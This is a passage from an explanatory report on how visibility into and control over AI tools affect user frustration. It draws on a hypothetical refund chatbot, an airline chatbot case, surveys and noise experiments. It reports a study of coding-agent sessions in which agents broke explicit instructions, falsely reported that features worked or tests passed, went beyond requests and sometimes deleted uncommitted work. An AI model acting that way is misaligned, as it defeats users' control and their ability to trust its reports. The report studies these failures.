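# Visibility and control as factors in user frustration with AI systems

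## What do visibility and control mean for someone using an AI tool?

Visibility is how much a person can find out about what an AI tool did, why, and what rules or settings governed it. Control is how much they can change what the tool does, by instructing it, adjusting it, stopping it, undoing its work or switching it off. A tool can offer plenty of one and little of the other. A thermostat's dial lets someone change a room's temperature but doesn't show why the heating came on last night. A delivery tracker shows every stop a parcel makes but doesn't let the recipient redirect it.

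Frustration is the unpleasant state that follows when something blocks a person from reaching a goal. Researchers in psychology and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied for decades how people respond to automation they cannot fully understand or direct. They began with autopilots and factory controllers. The same questions now apply to chatbots and to AI agents, which can also take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Few of these studies measure frustration itself. Most measure how much people say they trust a tool or whether they follow its output, which is only indirect evidence of frustration.

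### A chatbot with an old refund rule

In a hypothetical case, an online kitchen equipment shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but its support chatbot, which runs on a language model the shop rents from an AI company, keeps giving the old figure. On day 41, a customer asks the chatbot whether they can return a coffee grinder, reads that they can, and posts it, but the returns desk refuses the return.

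A customer using a chatbot can see its answer but not its instructions or the documents it draws on. She can rephrase the question, ask for a human or close the window, but none of that changes what the next customer will read.

The shop manager can read the instructions the shop wrote for the chatbot, the help pages it draws on and, probably, past conversations. He changes the instructions to 30 days. The answers improve for a while, but then the chatbot gives 60 days again, because an old help page is still in the folder it searches. His screen doesn't show which document an answer came from, so he has to guess.

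The company that built the model can retrain it and limit what any shop may do with it, but has no particular reason to know this shop's refund period. Its engineers could not fully explain why the model favoured one document over another in a single answer, and the decision to fix the problem by deleting one page is not up to them.

In this story the customer is the user, the person who works with a tool or receives its answers. The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the tool, often for other people to use. AI companies use "operator" in much the same way. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, operators are the companies and individuals that access Claude through a programming interface, typically to build products. OpenAI uses the term "developers" in its Model Spec (2025), a similar document.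 One person can be both user and operator, such as a programmer who builds an assistant and then uses it.

According to Anthropic, operators may customise Claude within limits that Anthropic sets, and users may adjust it further within limits that operators allow. An operator can, for instance, prevent users from changing the language of the replies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. A shop that deploys a support chatbot therefore largely determines how much control its customers have over it.

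Anthropic has Claude assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions, and it allows operators to give instructions without reasons. By default, Claude should at least be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This helps a customer whose question is off limits, but not the owner of the coffee grinder, who got a fluent but outdated answer.

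The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and that the airline's chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later explained that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, as the law firm Lerners points out, but Moffatt did not open it. This matters for visibility because people who have just received a clear answer have little reason to check it, even when the correct rule is one click away.

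### What people may want to see and change

"More visibility" can mean different information to different people. The manager already knows from the log what the chatbot did, but he wants to know which page or instruction led it to say 60 days. This is an explanation in the technical sense, which is information about why a model gave a particular answer or how it works in general. The customer cares more about whether the rule is 30 days or 60, and where it is written down. Someone whose AI agent has spent the night reorganising a folder simply wants a record of what it moved. A returns clerk who has learned to work around the chatbot's usual behaviour needs to know whether that behaviour has changed since last week.

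A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator or AI company places before a conversation. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Anthropic shares its system prompts while other AI labs keep theirs private, and that such prompts can change rapidly. A user who reads a published prompt learns which rules applied, but not why the AI gave a particular answer. She also may not learn what changed unless she kept an earlier version.

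Control divides by when it acts. The table sets out five kinds for the refund chatbot.

| Kind of control | Customer | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing beforehand | Can word the question carefully | Writes the instructions and chooses the documents |
| Steering or stopping during the work | Can rephrase, ask for a source or end the chat | Is usually not present in the conversation |
| Correcting or undoing afterwards | Can ask the shop to honour the answer | Can pay the refund anyway |
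| Changing future behaviour | Can only complain | Can delete the old page |
| Switching the tool off | Can avoid it, if the shop offers another route | Can take it down |

The customer has some control over her own conversation but none over the error, which is her problem. The manager can change future behaviour, but poor visibility makes that control much less useful. He cannot see where the 60 comes from, so he makes the wrong repair.

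Perceived control is how much control a person believes they have. A customer who presses a thumbs-down button in a shop's chat window may think she has helped to correct the chatbot, whether or not anyone at the shop reviews the feedback.

### Frustration, trust, reliance and adoption

Studies of AI tools report several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's expectation that the tool will do what they need, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is how much a person acts on the tool's output, and researchers measure it by observing what people do. Adoption is the decision to start using a tool and keep using it.

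A clerk at a returns desk might have to base every reply on a chatbot's draft, correcting the refund window from 60 days to 30 by hand forty times a day. She relies on the tool, but it frustrates her and she does not trust it about refunds. A customer seeking a refund on day 41 relies on the chatbot and trusts it, and she feels no frustration until she is refused. The manager chose the tool for both of them, and he may be content if the number of phone calls has dropped. A survey of current users misses people who quit out of frustration, so a low frustration figure can partly reflect their absence.

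Research on older machines also shows that trust and reliance can differ. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on AI still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine's automatic mode but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People will also rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Those who are confident in their own skill and doubt the machine tend to take manual control.

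This makes it risky to infer one outcome from another. A change to an AI tool may raise the trust users report without changing how much they use it, and use may rise because an employer told people to use the tool.

### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, whereas companies often try to maximise it. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and leads people to use the machine where they shouldn't, while distrust falls short of those capabilities and leads people to leave a good machine unused.

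Lee and See's review describes problems caused by both too much trust in automation and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

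The customer with the coffee grinder would have been better off with less trust, at least about refunds. People can calibrate their trust this finely. In laboratory work that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The returns clerk can reasonably trust the chatbot about opening hours but check everything it produces about refunds.

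Visibility helps users calibrate their trust only when it tells them something about what the system can do. Lee and See recommend showing a machine's past performance, showing intermediate results in a form people can follow, and explaining what its designers built it for. They also cite studies in which photographs, cool colours and a balanced layout raised trust in websites, although these features have no obvious link to how well a system works. Similarly, a friendlier chat window could make customers more confident in the 60-day answer.

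In the experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, consistent one, because people can work around a constant error. By that logic, a chatbot that always gives 60 is easier to work with than one that gives 60 on some days and 30 on others, as happened after the manager's partial repair.

Taking part in the work can also improve calibration. In one flight simulation, participants watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring manually for ten minutes were substantially better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. More recent work, such as *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, extends the same concern to AI agents, where people may defer to an output even when they have contrary evidence.

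### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even though it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people in all. In the basic version, participants played an admissions officer and used application details to forecast the percentile rank of real business students among their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how close they had come, others saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose to use either only their own estimates or only the model's for ten paid forecasts, each worth a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. Two of the studies replaced the students with US states, which participants ranked by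 number of departing airline passengers, and another offered a choice between the model and a different person.

Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet those who saw both sets bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. Counting only those who saw the model do better, the difference remains statistically significant in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. People seem to forgive human error more easily. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four of those studies, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

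The aversion is partial. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The studies measured reliance (the bet) and stated confidence, not frustration.

Seeing what the tool had done, which is a kind of visibility, put people off. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that openness about how an algorithm works could either make people more comfortable with it or make it obvious that the algorithm will err. Their participants also could not correct the model. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey suggested that people are harder on models partly because they expect humans to improve and models to stay fixed, and participants did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes. The refund chatbot fits that pattern, since a clerk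 who gets the period wrong needs to be told only once, while the chatbot will keep giving 60 until somebody finds the page. The 2015 studies did not test whether people would have kept betting on a model if they could correct it, though the same researchers later found people more willing to use a model whose forecasts they could adjust slightly.

Other experiments found the reverse of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The researchers calculated the weight each person put on the advice:

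weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The average was 0.45 when the label named an algorithm and 0.30 when it named other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the other. The gap also appeared for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Participants relied more on the algorithm even though they knew nothing about how it worked. Academic researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected participants to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

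The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that most people in the 2015 control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it too. Their own participants saw no record of the algorithm's mistakes. The preference for algorithmic advice that they found also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Still, seeing an algorithm fail does not always turn people against it. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study of logic problems in which people still preferred the advice of an "expert system" after seeing it err.

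## How often do people say they are frustrated because they cannot see or change what AI does?

Large surveys about AI seldom include this question directly, and the closest figures vary greatly with the wording. 61% of US adults say they would like more control over AI in their lives when a pollster offers that answer. When users of the chatbot Claude describe their worries in their own words, they mention errors more often than loss of control. Programmers working with AI agents complain most often that the agents ignore instructions, which a researcher could count as either an error or a lack of control.

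### The wish for more control

The 61% comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its figures represent the country better than a survey of volunteers would.

The Pew Research Center (2025) questionnaire had two questions on control. The first was about how much control people think they have over whether AI is used in their lives. Only 4% said a great deal and 9% quite a bit, while 30% said some, 40% not too much and 17% none. In the second, people chose between two statements, and 61% picked the one that begins "I'd like more control", while 17% said they were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were not sure.

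A year earlier, 55% wanted more control. The share who felt they had little or none hardly changed between the two surveys (59%, then 57%), and the share who were comfortable fell only from 19% to 17%. Most of the rise in people wanting more control matches a fall in "not sure", from 26% to 21%, so it looks more like people making up their minds than losing control they used to have. General unease has barely changed since then. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, against 50% the year before.

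The first question measures perceived control and the second measures a wish for more control, so neither measures frustration. "AI in your life" also covers much more than tools people choose for themselves. Someone might want a say in whether a bank's model judges her loan application but be content with the chatbot on her phone. Respondents also didn't have to give up speed or accuracy in exchange for more control. In the same survey, 73% said they would let AI help with day-to-day tasks at least a little. Ignorance of the technology can't fully explain the wish for control, because Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that AI experts largely want more control too.

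Pew asked whether people can tell that AI was involved, which is a more basic question than why it gave a particular answer. Pew found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Pew also asked roughly half the sample to imagine a helpful online customer service agent who later turned out to be a chatbot. Of these, 41% said they would feel worse about the experience after finding out, and 6% said they would feel better. The imagined chatbot made no mistakes, so errors cannot explain the displeasure. Some people may resent not knowing, and others may dislike dealing with AI.

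### When people name their own worries

People who say they want more control over AI when a pollster suggests it may not mention it unprompted. Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. It classed 8% of the answers as "No control over AI", another 9% as fear of AI taking over, and only 3% as AI mistakes. The largest group, 22%, worried about dependence, laziness or people thinking less. More people named control than mistakes, but the question made that more likely because it asked about risks to society, and few people would count an error such as giving one customer the wrong refund date. "No control over AI" can also refer to humanity's control as well as a user's.

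Errors are the most common concern among people who use AI regularly. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It asked about their hopes, and then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could count in several. The table shows the three most common concerns and a less common one related to control.

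| Concern | Share of interviewees | What Anthropic included |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations, the burden of checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Lost jobs, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, forced adoption |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, blocked legitimate uses |

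The gap between errors and lost autonomy is under five percentage points, and the categories overlap. Anthropic illustrates unreliability with an employee in Brazil who said, "I had to take photos to convince the AI it was wrong". The AI had made a mistake, but the employee is describing the struggle to correct it. Another interviewee, quoted under misinformation, objected to an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong" because it makes everything suspect. This complaint is also about visibility, since the assistant gives no sign of which answers need checking. None of Anthropic's 13 main categories is about being unable to see how AI reached an answer, so any such complaints had to be classified some other way. "Forced adoption", which would cover AI features that people cannot switch off, is included in autonomy and has no separate figure.

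In a separate count, 37% of interviewees discussed how AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced or observed this themselves. Concern about jobs, though not the most common worry, predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did. Overall, 67% of interviewees were positive about AI. All of them were active Claude users, so the sample leaves out anyone who had quit. They were also asked about how AI might develop, not about what had recently annoyed them.

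Surveys of people who stay away from chatbots do not show how often people are frustrated by a lack of visibility or control. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026*, and 51% did not use chatbots. The Pew Research Center (2026) offered those non-users five possible reasons. According to Search Engine Journal, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% were concerned about how their personal information would be used, and 45% did not trust chatbots to be accurate. The other two reasons were not knowing how to use a chatbot and fear of being judged, so none of the five covered being unable to correct or direct one. Someone who stopped using a chatbot because it kept ignoring her instructions would have had to choose "accuracy", or perhaps "lack of interest". The privacy answer also relates to visibility and control,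 but over personal data rather than the chatbot's behaviour.

### Errors that are hard to find and fix

Programmers make a useful comparison because they can often test what an AI tool produces. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarises the answers of more than 49,000 developers, whose use of AI tools had risen while their trust had fallen. Developers also chose from a list of problems they run into with AI, which comes closer to measuring frustration than a question about trust does. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

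The first complaint is about errors in code that is almost right. Such code may pass a quick look, and someone then has to find the flaw, whereas code that crashes at once is easy to reject. The second complaint is about the work needed to repair the code.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a returns clerk goes through 100 refund replies a day, all drafted by a chatbot. Her time is roughly:

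time = (drafts × time to check each) + (errors × time to fix each)

Chatbot A gets ten of the clerk's 100 daily drafts wrong but shows the date of the help page behind each answer. She spends one second checking each date and ten seconds correcting each error, or 200 seconds a day. Chatbot B gets only two drafts wrong but shows no source, so she spends 20 seconds looking up the rule for every draft. With the two corrections, that takes 2,020 seconds, or about 34 minutes, which is ten times as long even though Chatbot B makes a fifth as many errors. If someone asked the clerk what was wrong with Chatbot B, she might well say that it makes mistakes, although she spends nearly all of that time looking up rules.

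Accuracy still matters in its own right. If the chatbot were almost never wrong, the clerk would have little reason to check its work and would not mind the lack of sources. Her customers cannot check or correct the drafts, so they bear the full effect of any error she misses.

The newest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), suggests that developers' trust in AI output often depends on whether they can check it. The survey drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output from AI tools or agents in their workflow. Almost half (48.0%) chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

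Stack Overflow adds up these answers and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI, compared with 31% the year before. Much of the rise may come from the answers respondents could choose from. ADTmag reports that 46% of developers said in 2025 that they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. A developer who checks every line because she doubts the output could have said she distrusted the tools in 2025 and chosen "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind.

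Of the 13,945 developers who answered a question about sources, 93% considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite them. Citations offer a practical kind of visibility, because they let someone check an answer without knowing how the model works. Many developers already check answers elsewhere. In a smaller survey on learning, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 58% of respondents used AI together with technical documentation, while only 1% used AI alone. "Lack of trust in the results" was the main barrier to learning with AI for both weekly users (47%) and daily users (38%). The share may be lower among daily users because they have learned when to trust the tool, or because people who distrusted it have cut back.

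Despite these frustrations, 62% of developers in the 2026 survey had a favourable view of using AI tools. The respondents do not represent all developers because, as Our World in Data notes, frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

### What programmers object to while they work

Conversation logs avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember a complaint or pick it from a list. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, AI agents that edit files and run commands in a software project. The sessions came from 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. Some took place inside a code editor and others in a command-line window, where programmers tend to hand over larger tasks.

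The researchers counted a failure only if the programmer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The study did not sort failures by visibility and control, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation. The shares add to more than 100% because one episode could involve several failures.

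| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Missing control |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Depends on the case |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Missing visibility |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Plain error |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | Plain error |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Missing control |
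| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Plain error |

In the most common kind of episode, the programmer had already tried to control the agent. Some told it to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark tasks as done only after they had approved them, but it carried on as before even after repeated objections. One asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration workflow. Giving instructions provides little control if the agent doesn't follow them, though it is also fair to call these failures errors, and a programmer filling in a survey might do so.

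Misreported work is a visibility problem because the programmer relies on the agent's account of what it did. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or a test had passed, and the programmer found that this was false. Misread requests are harder to classify. In 44% of them, the programmer had left out something important and the agent made a plausible guess, such as building a page that scrolls endlessly when the programmer wanted numbered pages.

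In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of uncommitted work. Only 9.3% of episodes have a resolution visible in the logs, which probably understates how many problems programmers solved, because people report a failure more readily than they confirm a fix. In 91.5% of the visibly resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. The agent corrected itself in 3.0%, and the programmer took over in 5.5%. Takeovers were most common, at 13.3%, when the agent had done more than the programmer asked. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to an agent what to roll back.

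Corrections did not necessarily last. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without one. The difference could arise because some projects are harder than others. But the same types of failure tended to return, which is consistent with programmers fixing individual results without changing how the agent behaved.

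These logs probably undercount plain errors. A programmer who spots a small mistake in the code can fix it in the editor without telling the agent, so the fix never appears in the log. Programmers are more likely to object in writing when an agent breaks an instruction. The table therefore cannot show that lack of control is a bigger problem than faulty code. However, the errors most likely to be missing are those that programmers can easily see and fix, which should also frustrate them least.

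How often users object depends on what counts as an objection. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of command-line sessions in which users pushed back against the output in 41% of turns and interrupted the agent in 5%. Using their own stricter definition, they found about 13 failures per 100 turns in code editors and 5 per 100 on the command line. Even a clear objection doesn't prove frustration, since a programmer can calmly write "no, use the other library", and a frustrated user may quit without objecting.

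Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of failures per turn fell. Cases where the AI broke instructions or misreported its work made up a growing share of failures, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. The cause is uncertain because models, tasks and users all changed over that period. If the trend continues, lack of control and visibility may account for a larger share of programmers' complaints even as the tools improve.

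A survey could separate the possible causes of frustration by asking people what went wrong the last time an AI tool annoyed them, how they found out, whether they could fix it and how long that took. If the survey only offered a box for "inaccurate answers", a clerk who corrected a date in ten seconds and a customer left with an unwanted coffee grinder would both tick it.

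## Why does a tool that cannot be inspected or corrected frustrate people?

The simplest explanation is that a tool people cannot inspect or correct stops them from finishing their task. Psychologists and human-factors researchers have suggested others. People may tolerate a nuisance better when they believe they could stop it. They may also resist losing a choice they used to have, dislike being surprised by a machine, or resent being held responsible for results they couldn't influence. A single chatbot session can involve all of these, but they call for different remedies. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on noise and from hypothetical choices, and only some of it measures frustration.

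### When a person can't get the tool to do the job

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The Gulf of Execution is the gap between what the person wants and the actions the system allows. The Gulf of Evaluation is the gap between what the system did and what the person can make out. Useful control narrows the Gulf of Execution, and visibility narrows the Gulf of Evaluation.

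Norman's own refrigerator had both problems. It had one dial for the freezer and another for fresh food, but each seemed to affect both compartments, and the instructions said to wait 24 hours after any change. Norman suspected that there was only one cooling mechanism, with one dial setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. Nothing on the refrigerator explained this, and he could hardly figure out how to get the temperatures he wanted even though both controls worked.

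Norman divides a task into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out what to do and does it, then perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Suppose the returns clerk wants shorter replies to customers. She decides to ask the chatbot for them, settles on the words "keep it brief", and types them. The draft that comes back has five paragraphs and two apologies. She can see that it is too long, but she gets stuck at interpretation because she can't tell why. If "brief" was too vague, she should ask for 60 words. If the manager's instructions, which she can't see, require an apology and a summary of the policy, she needs to talk to him. If the model missed her request this time, she could send the same prompt again.

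A chat box makes the Gulf of Execution look smaller than it is because it accepts any sentence, but it doesn't show which words will change the answer. The same prompt can also produce different drafts, since language models usually generate text with some randomness. If the clerk's second attempt works, she doesn't know whether her new wording helped or she was lucky, and she may have the same trouble tomorrow.

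The programmers' logs that Tang and colleagues analysed show both problems. Programmers often left out something the agent needed to know, and agents often gave false accounts of their own work. Norman thought users become more frustrated when they are left "not knowing what options are available or what is happening", but he offered a theory with worked examples and did not measure frustration. He also warned that extra information can distract people from deciding what to do, so showing the clerk every document the chatbot searched might not help her.

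A tool that shows people little may frustrate them even if it works the first time, because blocked goals may not be the only cause of frustration. Norman suspected that the feeling of control matters too. He wrote that a powerful, "intelligent" system can turn its user into a passive observer, while a system with too little power leaves the user so much to work out that she also feels out of control.

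### A stop button that few people pressed

The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer separated the feeling of control from its use. *Making Your World More Livable*, which they wrote for general readers, describes an experiment in which two groups worked through identical noise. One group had a button that would stop the noise, but most people in that group never pressed it, so they heard as much noise as the other group.

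Once the noise ended, people who had worked without the button made errors in reading and arithmetic, had little tolerance for frustration and were unwilling to do favours for others. Those who had the button showed almost none of these effects. Since both groups heard the same noise, the difference probably came from the second group's belief that they could stop it.

Collins, Baum and Singer, in *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, tested control that people actually used. Participants solved arithmetic problems aloud for 21 minutes while a 95-decibel noise, a flashing light or both interrupted them 18 times at random, for eight seconds each time. One group knew a sequence of keys that would end the interruption, another could stop the noise but not the light, and a third kept trying to find a sequence that they had been told would work, although none existed. Afterwards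 everyone proofread a text for five minutes and then worked on a letter puzzle that they could quit at any time. These are the average results for people who faced both the noise and the light.

| What participants could stop | Errors found in proofreading | Time spent on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 67 seconds |
| The noise only | 46.7% | 120 seconds |
| The noise and the light | 53.6% | 153 seconds |

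Participants who faced neither noise nor light found 64.9% of the errors. Participants who could stop only the noise did better than those who could stop nothing, and they did not differ reliably from those who could stop both the noise and the light.

The group with no control resembles a clerk who keeps rewording a prompt that the manager's instructions will always override. But the result is harder to interpret because these participants spent 21 minutes failing at something they believed they could solve, and the failure itself may have worn them down. Participants with control also presumably heard less noise, because they cut it short. The earlier experiment with the unused button avoids both problems.

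Collins and colleagues link their findings to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying once they learn that nothing they do affects the outcome. A clerk in this state might stop correcting the chatbot and send its drafts unedited. Her manager would see fewer complaints and might conclude that the tool had improved.

Other research on noise measured how people felt. *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* exposed ten volunteers to loud noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. They reported more helplessness, tension and stress when they had no control. In a survey of 1,015 people for *Human response to environmental noise*, perceived control over aircraft noise predicted some of its effects better than the noise level did, though a survey can't show which caused which.

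The most direct evidence on frustration comes from *Sense of control and noise sensitivity affect frustration from interfering noise* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In two online experiments, a total of 193 participants tried to understand speech against background noise, while the researchers varied how much control participants felt they had over the noise level. This sense of control had a small effect on how frustrated participants said they were. In the second experiment, it lowered frustration when the noise was milder but made little difference when the noise was stronger. If AI tools work the same way, an undo button might calm a clerk who corrects an occasional draft but do little for one whose drafts are mostly wrong.

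Averill (1983), revisiting his review from ten years earlier, wrote that control sometimes reduces stress, sometimes increases it and sometimes does neither. He counted acting on a situation and having a choice as kinds of control, along with "cognitive control", which meant reducing uncertainty and making sense of events. In this report's terms, cognitive control is closer to visibility, so some of the benefit that psychologists attribute to control may come from understanding what is going on.

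The noise experiments suggest that a way to stop or undo an AI tool's work should reduce strain even if people rarely use it. A company that judged an undo button only by how often people clicked it would miss that benefit. Asking users whether they are annoyed could miss it too. Singer and Glass found that people complained about loud, regular noise that had no after-effects, but did not report being bothered by mild, unpredictable noise that had them.

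### Losing a choice

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people who lose a freedom they thought they had feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. In one early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues had students rate several records and led some of them to expect that they could choose one to keep. When one record then became unavailable, those students tended to like it more than before.

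Reactance depends on what people could do before as well as what they can do now. For example, two clerks might both have to send the chatbot's drafts unedited. One has never been able to edit them, while the other could until the shop removed the edit button on Monday. They now have the same tool, but Brehm's theory suggests that the clerk who lost the button would be angrier, especially if editing mattered to her. She might copy the drafts into another program to rewrite them, even if the chatbot's versions were good enough.

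This is almost the opposite of learned helplessness, in which people give up. Losing control can lead to both, and a person may resist at first and stop trying later.

Some people Anthropic interviewed worried about forced adoption, which takes away the freedom to work without AI. This worry fits reactance, but it also fits dislike of a tool that makes too many mistakes, and the interviews did not separate the two.

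### When the tool does something unexpected

*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines what happens when automation does something its operators did not expect. Much of its evidence comes from aircraft cockpits, where flight computers can change operating modes without an immediate command from the crew. Pilots then have to work out what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The surprise comes from a mismatch between the machine's behaviour and the crew's understanding of it, which poor feedback lets go unnoticed.

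An Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992 shows how serious this can be. Investigators considered it possible that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the same digits as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is much steeper. The crew had control over the autopilot, but only a small difference on the display showed which instruction they had given.

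A chatbot can surprise people in less dangerous ways. The customer with the coffee grinder had no reason to expect that the shop would reject an answer from its own chatbot. The manager thought he had fixed the refund period, and then the old figure came back. An AI agent has more chances to surprise people because it takes several steps between instructions, and a person may not discover a wrong step until the agent has built others on it.

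If surprise is the main cause of frustration, warning people should help even if they can't change anything. Noise research supports this to some extent. Singer and Glass report that predictable noise has smaller after-effects than unpredictable noise, and give the example of people who live beside a railway and no longer notice the regular trains. Lee and See similarly found that people cope better with a constant fault than an erratic one. However, the cockpit research was mainly about errors and safety, and surprised pilots aren't necessarily frustrated. An unexpected answer from a chatbot can also please the user.

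### Answering for results that someone else controls

The returns clerk may have to apologise for answers from a tool she didn't choose. Robert Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979) offers one reason this would wear her down. In surveys of American and Swedish workers, he found the most strain in jobs that combined heavy demands with little say over how to do the work. Madeleine Clare Elish later described how people can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

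Karasek measured exhaustion and depression, which are broader than frustration with a tool, and his survey predates modern AI by decades. Elish's argument is based on case studies of accidents. Neither shows how much being responsible adds to the annoyance of a bad chatbot answer, but together they suggest that the same error should bother the clerk more if her name is at the bottom of the email.

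Control can also make this problem worse. Suppose the manager gives the clerk an "approve" button and ten minutes to check 100 drafts. She has six seconds for each, which is too little time to look up the refund rule, but she is now easier to blame for mistakes because she approved the drafts. Averill observed that control sometimes increases stress, and this may be one reason. Collins and colleagues thought that the benefits of even partial control outweighed the burden of extra responsibility, but their participants were pressing keys to stop a noise, and nobody else suffered if they failed.

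The shop is in a similar position to the clerk, though it has more power. It is responsible to customers for what the chatbot tells them, as Air Canada was, but it cannot retrain the model it rents.

### Do people want control, or just better results?

A clerk might want to edit drafts because she likes being in charge, or because editing lets her remove mistakes. If she only wants to remove mistakes, she should care less about being able to edit as the drafts improve.

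Researchers who study why people reject algorithms treat control as one cause among several. Burton, Stein and Jensen, in *A systematic review of algorithm aversion in augmented decision making* (2020), sorted the causes into five groups:

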